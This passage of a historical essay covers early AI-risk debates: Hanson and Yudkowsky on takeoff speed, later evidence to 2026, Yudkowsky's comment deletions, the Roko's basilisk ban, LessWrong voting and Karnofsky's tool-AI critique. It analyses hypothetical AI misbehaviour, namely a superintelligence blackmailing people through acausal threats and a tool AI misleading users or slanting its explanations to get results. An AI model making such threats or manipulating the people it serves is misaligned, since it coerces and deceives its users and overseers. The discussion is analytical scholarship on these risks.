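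The objection depends on how many of a project's advances are its own. Suppose a project makes 1% of the advances it depends on and gets the other 99% from suppliers, universities and rivals. If it doubles its research ability, its overall rate of improvement rises by only 1%. If it made all of its own advances, the rate would double. Yudkowsky was imagining something close to the second case, and Hanson thought real projects would be much closer to the first.

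Hanson also argued from the history of economic growth. By his estimates, the hunter-gatherer economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900, and the industrial economy about every 15. Growth therefore sped up roughly 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. A third jump of similar size would make the world economy double in three weeks to three months. Neither earlier jump had let one family or firm take over the world, because other people copied the new methods or traded with those who had them.

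Hanson expected a change as abrupt as the ones Yudkowsky worried about, but spread across a whole economy. Yudkowsky replied that two past jumps in growth were too few to generalise from, and that both had happened while human brains stayed the same. Hanson thought theories that had worked on many familiar cases were a better guide to an unfamiliar one than new theories built for it. This was probably their deepest disagreement, and the history of growth could not settle it because they disagreed about whether that history was relevant.

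They also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. After Eurisko, Lenat spent decades on Cyc, a huge collection of everyday facts that people entered by hand. Hanson admired the project and concluded from it that a capable mind consists mostly of content, meaning a very large number of useful pieces of knowledge, and that architecture, its general design, matters less. He calculated that even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would multiply it by only about a million, and he doubted this would let one machine overtake the world. Content takes time to gather, and many people hold it, so a project that relies on content has a reason to trade.

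### What each conceded

Hanson accepted that growth could become extremely fast and that whoever led a transition might gain a great deal. He later conceded, in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), that the possibility of a sudden local takeoff was the main reason to work on AI risk so early, even though he thought such a takeoff unlikely. He reasoned that if machines improve gradually, people can wait to work on the risk until they know what the machines are like.

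Yudkowsky admitted that he could not say when a takeoff would begin or derive its speed from an equation. He called his method a "weak inside view", meaning that he reasoned from how the process works but claimed only rough conclusions. He also accepted that progress could be slow and widely shared. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he recast the question as one about the returns a machine gets from investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent. He kept his conclusion, but an economist could work on the question in this form. His earlier debate with Hanson was part of the paper's background.

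The two debated again in person in 2011, and two years later MIRI published their posts as a book of several hundred pages. The organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded thus published a critic of one of its central claims alongside him.

### Gradual takeoff after 2008

The best-known later version of the gradual view came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took the danger of misaligned AI much more seriously than Hanson did. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth in world output.

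Christiano argued that before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to transform the economy, so the powerful AI will arrive in a world full of strong competitors. This supports Hanson's conclusion about local takeovers with a different argument, which relies on competition between developers and needs no theory of farming or industry. It is therefore better evidence that Hanson's conclusion survived than that Christiano adopted Hanson's argument.

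Later researchers also drew on history, as Hanson had. The research group AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, examined 37 technological trends and in 2020 reported ten events, including the first atomic bombs, that each clearly produced more than a century of progress at once, judged by the earlier trend. Sudden jumps are therefore uncommon but real, a finding that falls between Hanson's reassuring examples and the alarming one of Fermi's reactor.

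In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, modeled how long AI could take to go from being able to do 20% of people's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. His median estimate was about three years. That is much slower than a takeoff in days or weeks, but it gives governments much less time than Hibbard had counted on.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

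Measurements of AI progress have mostly shown steep curves without a sudden break. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and tested models on the same tasks. They found that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its tests in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

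The curve is steady and models from several companies lie close to it, which supports Hanson's view. If ability doubles every four months, a company four months ahead of its rivals has twice their ability by this measure, which is a large commercial advantage but far from control of the world. The doubling time has shortened, which fits Yudkowsky's view better, though Hanson also expected growth to speed up.

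Knowledge has also spread as Hanson expected. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public. The leading companies keep their best models secret, as UberTool would have, but so far this has not stopped others from following them.

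AI is now improving AI, however. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that used Google's Gemini models to write and test programs. It sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Hanson could have cited this to show how little a local improvement achieves. But by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing part of their research, and progress had sped up again. These companies now supply much more of their own improvement than that 1%.

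The record on content and architecture is mixed too. Language models get much of their ability from an enormous body of human writing, which is content in Hanson's sense, and training them takes huge computing centres that no basement project could afford. But a fairly simple general design learned the knowledge from text, without anyone entering it fact by fact as Lenat's staff had done for Cyc, and the same design worked for many kinds of problem. Hanson had also expected the great change to come from emulations, detailed computer copies of particular human brains, and nobody has made one.

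Hanson has so far been right that no single project would leave the others far behind, but events count against his expectation that general methods would matter little. Yudkowsky's argument would be tested directly if machines carried out nearly all AI research without human help. That has not yet happened, and the acceleration of 2026 makes it unwise to treat the steady progress before it as a refutation.

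### Caledonian and the deleted comments

Caledonian's best-documented clash with Yudkowsky came a few months before the takeoff debate, when Yudkowsky was writing a series of posts about the nature of morality. The subject mattered to Friendly AI because anyone who wants a machine to do what is right has to say what "right" means. One post described a plan to have an AI study human brains and work out morality from them, so that its programmers would not have to write the moral rules by hand. *[SEQ RERUN] Mirrors and Paintings*, a later repost, gives the original date as 23 August 2008.

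Around then Yudkowsky told a reader named Brian that he had been away at a conference and could not "repair the blog commentary" until after Caledonian had diverted the discussion. He said the comments no longer looked objectionable because they had been "cleaned", but that anyone who wanted to see the objectionable parts could look for quotations in other people's replies. His wording suggests that he had cut passages and left the rest. This kind of moderation is awkward for the critic, because readers see a comment under the critic's name and may not realise it has been altered.

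Replies preserve some of Caledonian's objections from this period. He compared Yudkowsky's account of morality to a castle in the air whose builder claims that the roof holds up the foundation. He also asked why anyone should care about a moral code that Yudkowsky had "arbitrarily chosen to call right". The tone was scornful, but if an AI is to follow human values because people happen to have them, it is reasonable to ask what makes those values right. The commenter who quoted him answered that no moral theory has a solid foundation, so Yudkowsky's was no worse than the rest.

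In the same message to Brian, Yudkowsky gave a long and courteous answer to another critic, Richard, who thought a morality that held for every possible mind was more likely to be correct. Yudkowsky replied that no morality could persuade all possible minds, and that Richard's preference for a universal one was itself a human intuition, with no better claim to be right than the intuition that happiness is good. Richard challenged the foundations of the theory just as Caledonian did, but Yudkowsky did not remove him. This is the best available evidence that Yudkowsky moderated commenters for their conduct and not for the content of their objections.

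He explained his reasons more fully several years later, in an argument about deleting comments on LessWrong. He said Caledonian had followed each of his posts on Overcoming Bias with something unpleasant, which made the work "un-fun". He had tried to talk himself out of the feeling and had asked other readers not to reply, but neither had worked. He thought he would probably have stopped writing if he had not started deleting comments. He also said Caledonian had succeeded in turning the blog towards "troll comments and discussion of troll comments". He mentioned deletions but not a ban.

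Several people objected to the personal reason. One argued that a moderator who judges criticism by how it feels will lose unpleasant criticism worth having and keep the pleasant, useless kind. This critic wanted moderators to show hostile commenters a better way to disagree, warn them in public, and remove them only if they failed to improve. Another reader, who read the old posts later, had found Caledonian's comments "often sharp", in both senses, but realised they had seen only the ones that survived.

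The best defence of the moderation came from someone who had once left another website because one person replied negatively to everything they wrote. Each reply could have passed for honest disagreement, and the administrators saw no reason to act, but the pattern made writing there unbearable. A reader who sees only one deleted comment may therefore misjudge the decision, in either the moderator's favour or the critic's, and after Yudkowsky's clean-up, later readers could not examine the pattern for themselves.

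### The case for early moderation

In April 2009, eight months after the clean-up, Yudkowsky published *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* on the new LessWrong site. The essay doesn't mention Caledonian. It warns about fools who drive out good members, and bases that warning on an argument about why communities fail to act in time.

1. Spam has forced almost every forum to have some way of deleting posts. A forum that lets a fool stay is therefore choosing not to use it.
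2. People get their horror of censorship from universities, where it costs little. High fees keep most outsiders away, and students worry about their grades. Scholars who praise free speech are like pacifists in a country whose soldiers guard the border.
3. The damage begins small. One fool makes a forum slightly less enjoyable, and lost enjoyment seems too trivial a reason to silence anyone. But nobody has to stay on a forum, so a forum that stops being enjoyable loses its members.
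4. When a moderator finally acts, members who distrust the moderator treat it as a seizure of power. Yudkowsky attributed this to an instinct from hunter-gatherer life, where people had to stop any one man from becoming chief.
5. The instinct is a poor guide online, where anyone can walk away from a bad ruler, as he had once done himself. Moderators should therefore act before they are certain, and ordinary members should use their votes in the same spirit.

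Yudkowsky's evidence is his own experience. He wrote that he had watched communities decay "over and over" while he urged their moderators to do more, but he did not name the communities or compare them with forums that had moderated strictly. He gave abusive moderation two sentences, saying that a community with seriously abusive moderators was probably not worth saving and that people alleged such abuse more often than it happened.

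The argument depends mostly on its fifth step, which assumes that members have somewhere else to go. A moderator who had used the essay as a guide for almost ten years pointed this out in 2018, after a few large companies had come to control most online discussion. The problem also existed on LessWrong from the start, to a lesser degree, because the Singularity Institute recruited there and critics who chose to leave would lose that audience.

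### A moderator with a side

Another commenter wrote that moderation easily turns into enforcing a dogma, especially when the moderator is also a leading contributor, and that a moderator should be "a neutral referee". The essay only partly answers this objection. Yudkowsky's support for moderators who opposed him shows that he was willing to live under the rule he recommended, but not that he could fairly judge an attack on his own post, as he had to with Caledonian.

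A participant who had been both a moderator and a victim of moderators proposed that forums mark every deletion, show which moderator made it, write down their criteria and hold moderators to the same rules. The participant also proposed that someone other than the moderator concerned hear appeals. Yudkowsky's clean-up met one of these conditions, since he said publicly that he had done it. Hanson was an obvious person to hear an appeal, because he ran Overcoming Bias and had no stake in Yudkowsky's theory of morality.

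The discussion under the essay showed how hard it is for a community to recognise a fool. One commenter recalled going to a Christian youth forum for some easy debating and finding that a few articulate sceptics gradually came to dominate it, until the other members avoided saying anything the sceptics would ridicule. The commenter plainly enjoyed this, but by the essay's reasoning the Christians should have banned the sceptics early on.

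The warning also worried someone it wasn't meant for. A newcomer called byrnema, who had some sympathy for religion, wondered whether she was the fool, apologised to Yudkowsky and said goodbye. Several members told her that her comments were fine and she should stay. Others told her to take the hint, and one proposed that LessWrong openly declare itself for atheists only. Somebody asked whether that would keep out Robert Aumann, an observant Jew whose theorem the site's members admired. The proposer said no and conceded the point.

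Within one discussion, a general case for removing fools had become a proposal to exclude people for a belief. Other members resisted it, and byrnema kept participating. But she had done nothing disruptive, and she had responded to the essay by apologising, which a confident troll would have been unlikely to do.

In 2011, a moderator of a forum about the computer game *World of Warcraft* described a longer-running example. The forum was well known for strict moderation and had produced excellent mathematical models of the game for six years. By then, discussion of anything that people could not quantify had nearly died out. Strict moderation had protected the quality of the discussion, but it had also hidden some mistakes. Moderators rejected posts that questioned a model unless the writer had detailed proof of an error, so members trusted the weak models as much as the strong ones. The moderator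 admitted that a game is a much narrower problem than most communities face.

### Why Hanson got a hearing

Owning the blog gave Hanson protections that Caledonian lacked. He could publish at full length on the same page as Yudkowsky, choose his own starting point, and continue for as long as he liked. Nobody could cut his posts while he was at a conference. A commenter can only write below someone else's argument and has to object on that person's terms.

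It doesn't explain why people kept answering him. After Yudkowsky moved to LessWrong in 2009, Hanson had no control over the site where most of the argument happened, yet the debates and the book followed. In 2017 Yudkowsky was still arguing with him, about AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that a simple general method could surpass accumulated human knowledge. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task.

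Tone seems to explain the deletions better than it explains Hanson's influence. Richard had no ownership of the blog and still got a careful reply, while Caledonian's question about the foundations of morality was so scornful that Yudkowsky stopped wanting to read it. But courtesy alone would not have kept people discussing Hanson's objection for so long. He also offered a rival account of how growth works, with figures that others could check and predictions that could turn out wrong. In his surviving remarks, Caledonian identifies a weakness in Yudkowsky's theory but offers no alternative, which gave later writers less to build on. Because of the deletions, it is impossible to know whether he ever offered one.

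## The deletion of Roko's post

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a well-meaning superintelligence might punish people who had known about it and done too little to help build it. Yudkowsky removed the post within hours and banned the subject for more than five years. Unlike his earlier actions against Loosemore and Caledonian, which targeted individuals, the ban stopped everyone from discussing the idea on the site, even to refute it.

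Roko accepted the dominant framing, that a superintelligence would need the right goal, but he thought the goal Yudkowsky had proposed might be the wrong one. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account, describes him as a respected and prolific poster who was then an intern at the Singularity Institute.

### The argument

Yudkowsky's proposal was "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought further. Roko combined it with one of Yudkowsky's ideas about decision theory. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's Basilisk* explains that idea through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing.

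Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, recommends defecting, because defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice, so you will either get $10 each or $1 each. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory recommends cooperating in this case.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if the two players' choices don't always match. If they match with probability p, a player who takes this into account expects 10p dollars from cooperating and p + 15(1 − p) dollars from defecting, so cooperating is better when p is above 62.5%. The players don't have to meet, or even live at the same time, as long as each can predict the other well enough. Roko applied this reasoning to a threat.

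1. An AI that pursued CEV would want to have existed sooner. More than 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them.
2. It cannot change the past. But people who foresee that it will punish them for not helping have a reason to help now.
3. The AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about existential risks (risks of human extinction or something comparably final) and gave less than their whole disposable income to reduce them. If they had died, it could punish simulated copies of them.
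4. A threat can't influence somebody who has never thought of it. People who have thought about it make better targets, so merely reading the argument would put a reader in danger.

Because of the last step, the idea was later named after the basilisk, a legendary creature that kills with a glance. The third step also depends on people caring about what happens to a simulated copy of themselves as if it were happening to them.

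Roko wanted the Institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not use "negative incentives" on people who were trying to reduce existential risk, though journalists have often retold his argument as an appeal for donations. He also suggested an odd way out for worried donors, who could buy a lottery ticket and commit to giving away the winnings. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer would win and give the money away.

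### Why most people reject it

Other LessWrong users generally rejected the argument at the time. Their simplest objection was that once the AI exists, nothing it does can change what people gave in 2010, so punishing them would waste resources. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2014 that this objection is inconclusive, because someone could also make it against cooperating with a distant copy of oneself, which his own theory recommends.

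Yudkowsky put more weight on how little people knew about the AI. The threat works only if a person's prediction depends closely on what the AI will do. Nobody in 2010 could inspect the AI's code, so people would be equally frightened whether or not it intended to carry out the punishment. The AI would therefore do best to leave them afraid and not carry it out. He thought nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target, even if they tried.

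A target can also refuse. Suppose an AI gains 10 units if the target gives in to a threat and loses 1 unit if the target refuses and the AI carries it out. The AI gains on average only if the chance of the target giving in is above 1 in 11, so it has no reason to threaten someone it knows will always refuse. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai developed, seems to support such refusals, because an agent following it chooses a whole policy in advance instead of judging each action separately. But according to the Alignment Forum's account, nobody has fully formalised the theory or defined an equilibrium free of blackmail.

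The argument also shares a weakness with Pascal's wager, as Roko said in 2020. A different AI might punish people for helping the first one, and nobody has grounds for thinking either AI much more likely than the other. Yudkowsky added that an AI with humanity's values would not torture people. Roko's argument works only if all of these objections fail, so the fact that decision theory is unfinished does little to support it.

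### The reasons for the deletion

Yudkowsky first replied in the thread, partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and wrote that thinking about blackmailers in enough detail was the only thing that could give them a motive to carry out the blackmail. He said he was banning the post to avoid giving people nightmares or giving distant superintelligences that motive, though he doubted that anyone knew enough detail to do the latter. Roko had mentioned that somebody at the Institute was already having nightmares.

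A notice then replaced the post. RationalWiki's copy of the notice says that the original had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers and that this alone would justify removing it. The notice ended with "KILLTHREAD", an expression from SL4. Yudkowsky did not ban Roko, who deleted all his own posts and comments and left. Roko returned briefly a few months later and wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas".

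In a longer explanation in 2014, Yudkowsky said he had never believed that an AI pursuing CEV would punish anyone, but had feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work. He thought such ideas could not benefit anybody, so the probability of the danger did not matter to him. He was also indignant at the example Roko had set by publishing an idea that Roko himself thought might harm readers. Yudkowsky admitted that shouting at Roko had been foolish, and RationalWiki quotes him as calling the removal "a huge mistake".

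The two accounts are mostly consistent, since Yudkowsky had already written in 2010 that the obvious course was to ignore all such blackmail. But he had also told readers that Roko had potentially given superintelligences more motive to do "extremely evil things", so readers who concluded that he took the argument seriously were not unreasonable.

His claim that the idea had no possible benefit is the weakest part of the explanation. Roko had described a possible flaw in the Institute's own plan for Friendly AI. Designers need to know if a proposed goal would lead a machine to threaten its supporters, and even if it would not, they could learn something by working out why.

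Yudkowsky deleted the post because of its content, since rewording it would not have prevented the deletion. But the post did not deny that AI was dangerous.

### A threat against the moderator

In the autumn of 2010 a user called waitingforgodel promised to raise existential risk by 0.0001% every time Yudkowsky censored a post or comment. In December the user reported in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours* (waitingforgodel, 2010) that Yudkowsky had removed a post that day and that they had retaliated 20 minutes later. The method was to send emails, and perhaps make phone calls, promoting a law that conservatives would probably like and that the user believed would make the first superintelligence less likely to be friendly.

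One commenter calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive was equivalent to about 6,790 deaths, in return for one deleted blog post. Others noted that this left out the people who would never be born. The one-in-a-million figure was invented, though, since nobody could measure how an email affected the chance of extinction.

The user denied that this was blackmail, comparing it to a $100 fine for driving without a seat belt, which also works by threatening people. The comparison points to a gap in the theory that was supposed to defeat Roko's argument. Anyone who plans to refuse blackmail but accept fair bargains has to be able to tell the two apart, and one participant in the arguments over the deletion admitted not knowing how to do that formally.

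Yudkowsky ignored the threat, as he had advised people to ignore threats from future machines. He kept deleting posts, and waitingforgodel claimed to have retaliated. Refusing to give in removes the incentive to make threats, but it does not stop someone who carries them out regardless.

### The arguments of December 2010

The ban probably protected some readers and frightened others. Some welcomed the deletion in their replies to waitingforgodel. One who had never seen Roko's post was pleased that Yudkowsky had removed it, and another said the idea was the only thing they knew that they wished they didn't. A third had not taken the idea seriously on first reading, and became badly distressed only after seeing how seriously other people took its removal.

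The deletion also hid arguments that could have reassured readers. According to RationalWiki, the deleted discussions were full of counterarguments, and frightened readers began emailing RationalWiki's editors for help because LessWrong would not discuss the subject.

Users also argued that month over whether the deletion was censorship. One defender of the deletion reasoned that people rightly oppose censorship because it usually protects somebody's power or stops people from learning how to do something, and thought neither reason applied here. The defender argued that if Roko's idea was false, it did not deserve protection, and if it was true, no informed person would want to read it. The defender also compared the deletion to a website removing spam, which nobody calls censorship.

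Critics replied that people learn a lot from discussing false ideas, and that the ban also covered correct explanations of why Roko's idea was false. The defender conceded that a moderator would still need some positive reason to remove a post. The comparison with spam also leaves out that Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's own plan.

Members who thought the idea dangerous could not fully explain why without spreading it, so they had to ask others to trust them. Yudkowsky asked one critic whether he and several long-standing members were supposed to be stupid about something so obvious. The critic answered that most of the objectors were outside the Institute's circle and so might judge the harm of the deletion with less bias.

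Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, thought trust was the central problem. He accepted that some information needs suppressing and believed that Yudkowsky was probably honest, but he considered the danger far too unlikely. He argued that when an organisation claims to be hiding something for the public good, outsiders can learn nothing about its real aims from that claim, and that only transparency could reveal them. He also thought Yudkowsky had not achieved enough for people to take such an extraordinary claim on his word.

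This was a fair demand of an organisation that asked the public for money. But nobody can be transparent about an idea that really is dangerous to read, so Kruel's standard would count against a justified deletion as much as an unjustified one. A defender suggested that he watch for a pattern of banned topics instead. Another participant offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban a second topic within 20 months, not counting things like spam and threats.

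### How the ban spread the idea

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added the story to RationalWiki's coverage of LessWrong and inferred that LessWrong's users believed the argument. The users could not correct this on their own site. RationalWiki remained the main source on the story for several years, although its editors at first thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme when he was criticising it.

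In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By 2018 it had reached the gossip pages, after a shared joke about it helped start a romance between Elon Musk and the musician Grimes (*Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together*, The Conversation). That year the anthropologist Beth Singler treated it as a form of implicit religion in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2018).

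Without the ban, readers might well have forgotten the post. According to RationalWiki, people had often posted silly extrapolations of LessWrong's ideas, and readers had downvoted and ignored almost all of them.

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong's readers and former readers, 73% of the roughly 2,080 people who answered the question knew what the basilisk was. About 5% of those who gave an opinion thought Roko's argument was correct. Some 21% had felt anxious about it at some time, including 12% who said they worried about everything, but fewer than 6% were worried when they took the survey. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may not represent the whole readership.

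LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015 and published its own explanation of the affair. Users could discuss the subject again, though moderators could still remove poor discussions. One later post, *Roko's Basilisk May Work on Humans*, warns anxious readers that it may distress them, then examines the counterarguments at length.

### Research on threats

Threats between agents that reason about one another were already a research subject in 2010. That March, four months before Roko's post, Stuart Armstrong wrote on LessWrong about "acausal blackmail", a threat that works through prediction, without contact between the parties. He took the idea from a talk Yudkowsky had given at an Institute workshop on decision theory. The subject matters for AI because advanced systems may be able to predict one another far better than people can, or even read one another's code.

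The best evidence of self-censorship comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2014 that he knew of further obstacles to Roko's argument but was not discussing them in case his stated reasoning had a flaw. He thought experts should never discuss such hazards in public, even to explain why a particular one fails. Members who agreed with him had complained in 2010 that they could not speak freely, and RationalWiki describes later posts whose writers tried to discuss the matter without saying what it was.

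These people withheld arguments, but none of them reported giving up a research project. Yudkowsky's rule may have had more effect than the ban, because it applied everywhere and did not end in 2015. That effect would be hard to detect, since a researcher who followed the rule would leave no deleted post as evidence.

Work on the underlying theory continued. The Institute published Yudkowsky's long paper on timeless decision theory in 2010. Later, while the ban was still in force, it published *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, which discusses updateless decision theory and its open problems. LessWrong users could still discuss how distant agents might cooperate. The ban covered one alarming application of the theory, but its limits were unclear enough that a cautious writer might have avoided writing about threats altogether.

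More work appeared in public after the ban. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argued that people who care about distant civilisations should take those civilisations' values into account, because this makes it more likely that similar reasoners there will do the same. The paper deals with cooperation, but relies on the same kind of link between separate decisions that Roko had used. It is available from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent very large-scale future suffering.

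The Center has also studied threats directly, in a 2020 research agenda by Jesse Clifton that covers bargaining failures, commitments and threats between AI systems. One defence it considers is a "surrogate goal". Suppose a company gives its negotiating AI the added goal of preventing the deletion of a worthless file, and the AI will concede as much to protect the file as to protect the company's factory. A blackmailer can then threaten to delete the file and expect the same payment, and if the talks fail, the company loses only the file. The scheme works only if the blackmailer has no separate wish to damage the factory and believes the AI has the new goal.

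Yudkowsky later discussed a related problem openly. In his example, two players can divide $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't, and one demands $6. Yudkowsky, who regards $5 as fair, would accept the demand with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding more than $5. This avoids the need to decide which demands count as blackmail, but the two players still need similar ideas of what is fair.

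Most of this work on threats came after October 2015, so it doesn't show that the ban was harmless while it lasted. The ban may have delayed public work by several years, particularly among people who relied on LessWrong for discussion. The ban is less likely to explain the lack of a general theory of blackmail, because the Alignment Forum's account still listed that problem as unsolved after the ban ended.

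The affair may also have hurt the field's reputation. The critic who answered Yudkowsky in December 2010 thought it made the field look like a joke and would put off scholars outside the Institute's circle. Some may well have stayed away for that reason, but people seldom record why they didn't enter a field.

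## LessWrong's voting rules and two critics of 2012

Yudkowsky needed a moderator's powers to remove Roko's post, but ordinary LessWrong readers could hide a comment by voting it down. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted a long case against donating to the Singularity Institute, and it became one of the site's most upvoted posts. Richard Loosemore, whom Yudkowsky had banned from SL4 in 2006, commented underneath that Karnofsky had not gone far enough, and readers voted the comment down.

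### How votes hid a comment

Each reader could add one point to a comment's score or take one away. By default, the software collapsed any comment that scored below −3, along with all its replies, and left a notice that the score was below the threshold. Readers could click the notice to open the thread, or change their settings so that nothing was collapsed. The software also limited how often users with negative total karma could post.

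Suppose two readers upvote a comment and six downvote it. Its score is −4, so it folds. One more upvote would bring it back, but most people reading the page no longer see it or its replies, including any good ones. A comment with 52 upvotes and 56 downvotes also scores −4 and folds, although nearly half the voters approved of it.

A user's lifetime downvotes could not exceed four times their karma, while upvotes had no cap. Someone with 600 points could cast 2,400 downvotes, but if they cast 2,000 and then fell to 100 points, their cap would drop to 400 and they could not downvote again until their karma rose above 500. In 2012 one critic reported needing 413 more points to downvote at all, and argued that the rule let a high-karma elite control what others read. Another user replied that LessWrong had adapted its system from Reddit's open-source code, so laziness was a likelier explanation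 than malice. That may well be right about the motive, but the cap still gave popular members more power than unpopular ones to hide comments.

It is also unclear how well scores measured quality. In February 2012 a user noticed that highly rated posts often had a comment saying "upvoted". The independent researcher Gwern then informally tested whether a post's first comment affects its later score, as described in *LW anchoring experiment*. The measured effect was medium to large, but it may not be real because the data did not fit the distribution the analysis assumed.

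### Karnofsky's critique

GiveWell (2010) had already published Karnofsky's view that AI carried enormous risks and deserved serious discussion, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell's followers kept asking about the Institute, and Karnofsky (2012) gave his full reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted them only on LessWrong because he thought everyone interested would see them there. Reviewers of a draft included Luke Muehlhauser of the Institute; Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic; and Alexander Kruel, who had objected to the ban on Roko's idea.

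Karnofsky's first objection was that a machine built to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extremely dangerous. Even if the Institute had a seemingly airtight argument for its design, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have translated their values into mathematics wrongly, the values might have terrible consequences that nobody foresaw, or the machine might have the right goal but a wrong picture of the world. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers still make such mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. He said that switching on such a machine without experiments would be "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory".

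His second objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. He wrote that a tool and an agent differ in one step of their programs.

1. Both calculate which action would do most to increase some quantity, using the data they have.
2. An agent then carries out that action. A tool displays it, with its likely consequences and some alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person.

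In the hospital example, a tool would only print its plan to sedate everybody, and the staff would discard the plan and ask a better question. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in almost all existing software, and that a powerful tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent. Some of the Institute's supporters had told him that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would not apply a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security measures.

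Finally, he thought the Institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions, including a sudden jump to general intelligence. He thought ordinary software might first change the world so much that present theories would be useless. He also thought there was a greater than 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

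The rest of the post was about the organisation. Karnofsky saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and little effort to test its ideas against results. He found no good evidence for its supporters' belief that they were unusually rational, and warned that this belief could lead them to blame other people's reasoning whenever an argument failed to persuade. He was also troubled by a theft of $118,803, or 22% of the Institute's $541,080 annual budget. He rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny, and noted that Yudkowsky rejected it as well. He concluded that withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's own mission than giving it.

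### What the Institute conceded

Before the post appeared, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past incompetence, or wrong for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He put the tool argument in the second group. Under the post, he listed what had changed since he joined the staff in September 2011.

| Matter | Before September 2011 | By May 2012 |
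|---|---|---|
| Donor records | No database, or a very broken one | A comprehensive database |
| Planning | No strategic plan | A plan approved by the board |
| Public reporting | Very little | Monthly progress reports |
| Research | No list of open problems | A long list with references |
| Accounts | The accountant's recommendations ignored | Work under way to follow them |
| Bank balances | So little checking that the theft went unnoticed | Three or four people checking regularly |

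Karnofsky's post can't have caused these changes, because the Institute had made them before he published it. He had raised some of the same complaints in a 2011 interview with its representatives, and that may have had an effect. But Muehlhauser credited the changes to the new staff and his own reading of basic guides to running a charity.

Yudkowsky commented that the improvements had required more money than was available in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many of them had cost very little and that the real barrier had been "a gap in general rationality". When Muehlhauser phoned the Institute's advisers after taking over, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the funding had let it survive until it found someone who could.

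Some readers admired this frankness. But another, commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, reasoned that if the Institute had overlooked standard advice on running a charity, it might also have overlooked basic points when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This is a fair reason for caution, though people can be bad managers and still be right about a technical question.

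### The reply on tool AI

Yudkowsky answered the tool argument in a June post that scored 152 points. His main criticism was that displaying a plan is harder than it sounds. A chess program can recommend a move, but its full reason for the move is a search through billions of positions. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check it. They will want explanations they can understand, so the programmers will have to make the machine choose its explanations by their effect on people.

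That choice can go wrong in the same ways as any other goal. A machine rewarded for leaving users with accurate beliefs may favor self-fulfilling predictions, and one rewarded for good results may mislead users into producing them. Yudkowsky concluded that a tool would need much the same mathematics and the same specialists as a Friendly agent.

This reply is strong against a tool that predicts the effects of its own reports, but weaker against a program that makes its calculation and prints a summary without considering how people will react. The learning agent in Hibbard's prize paper avoids slanting its report by the same means. However, people may not understand such a summary, so making the program safer can make it less useful. Yudkowsky accepted that a tool might turn out to be the best approach. He denied that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing it, because none of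 the well-known researchers who had thought about AI risk, from I. J. Good to Marvin Minsky, had treated it as the obvious answer.

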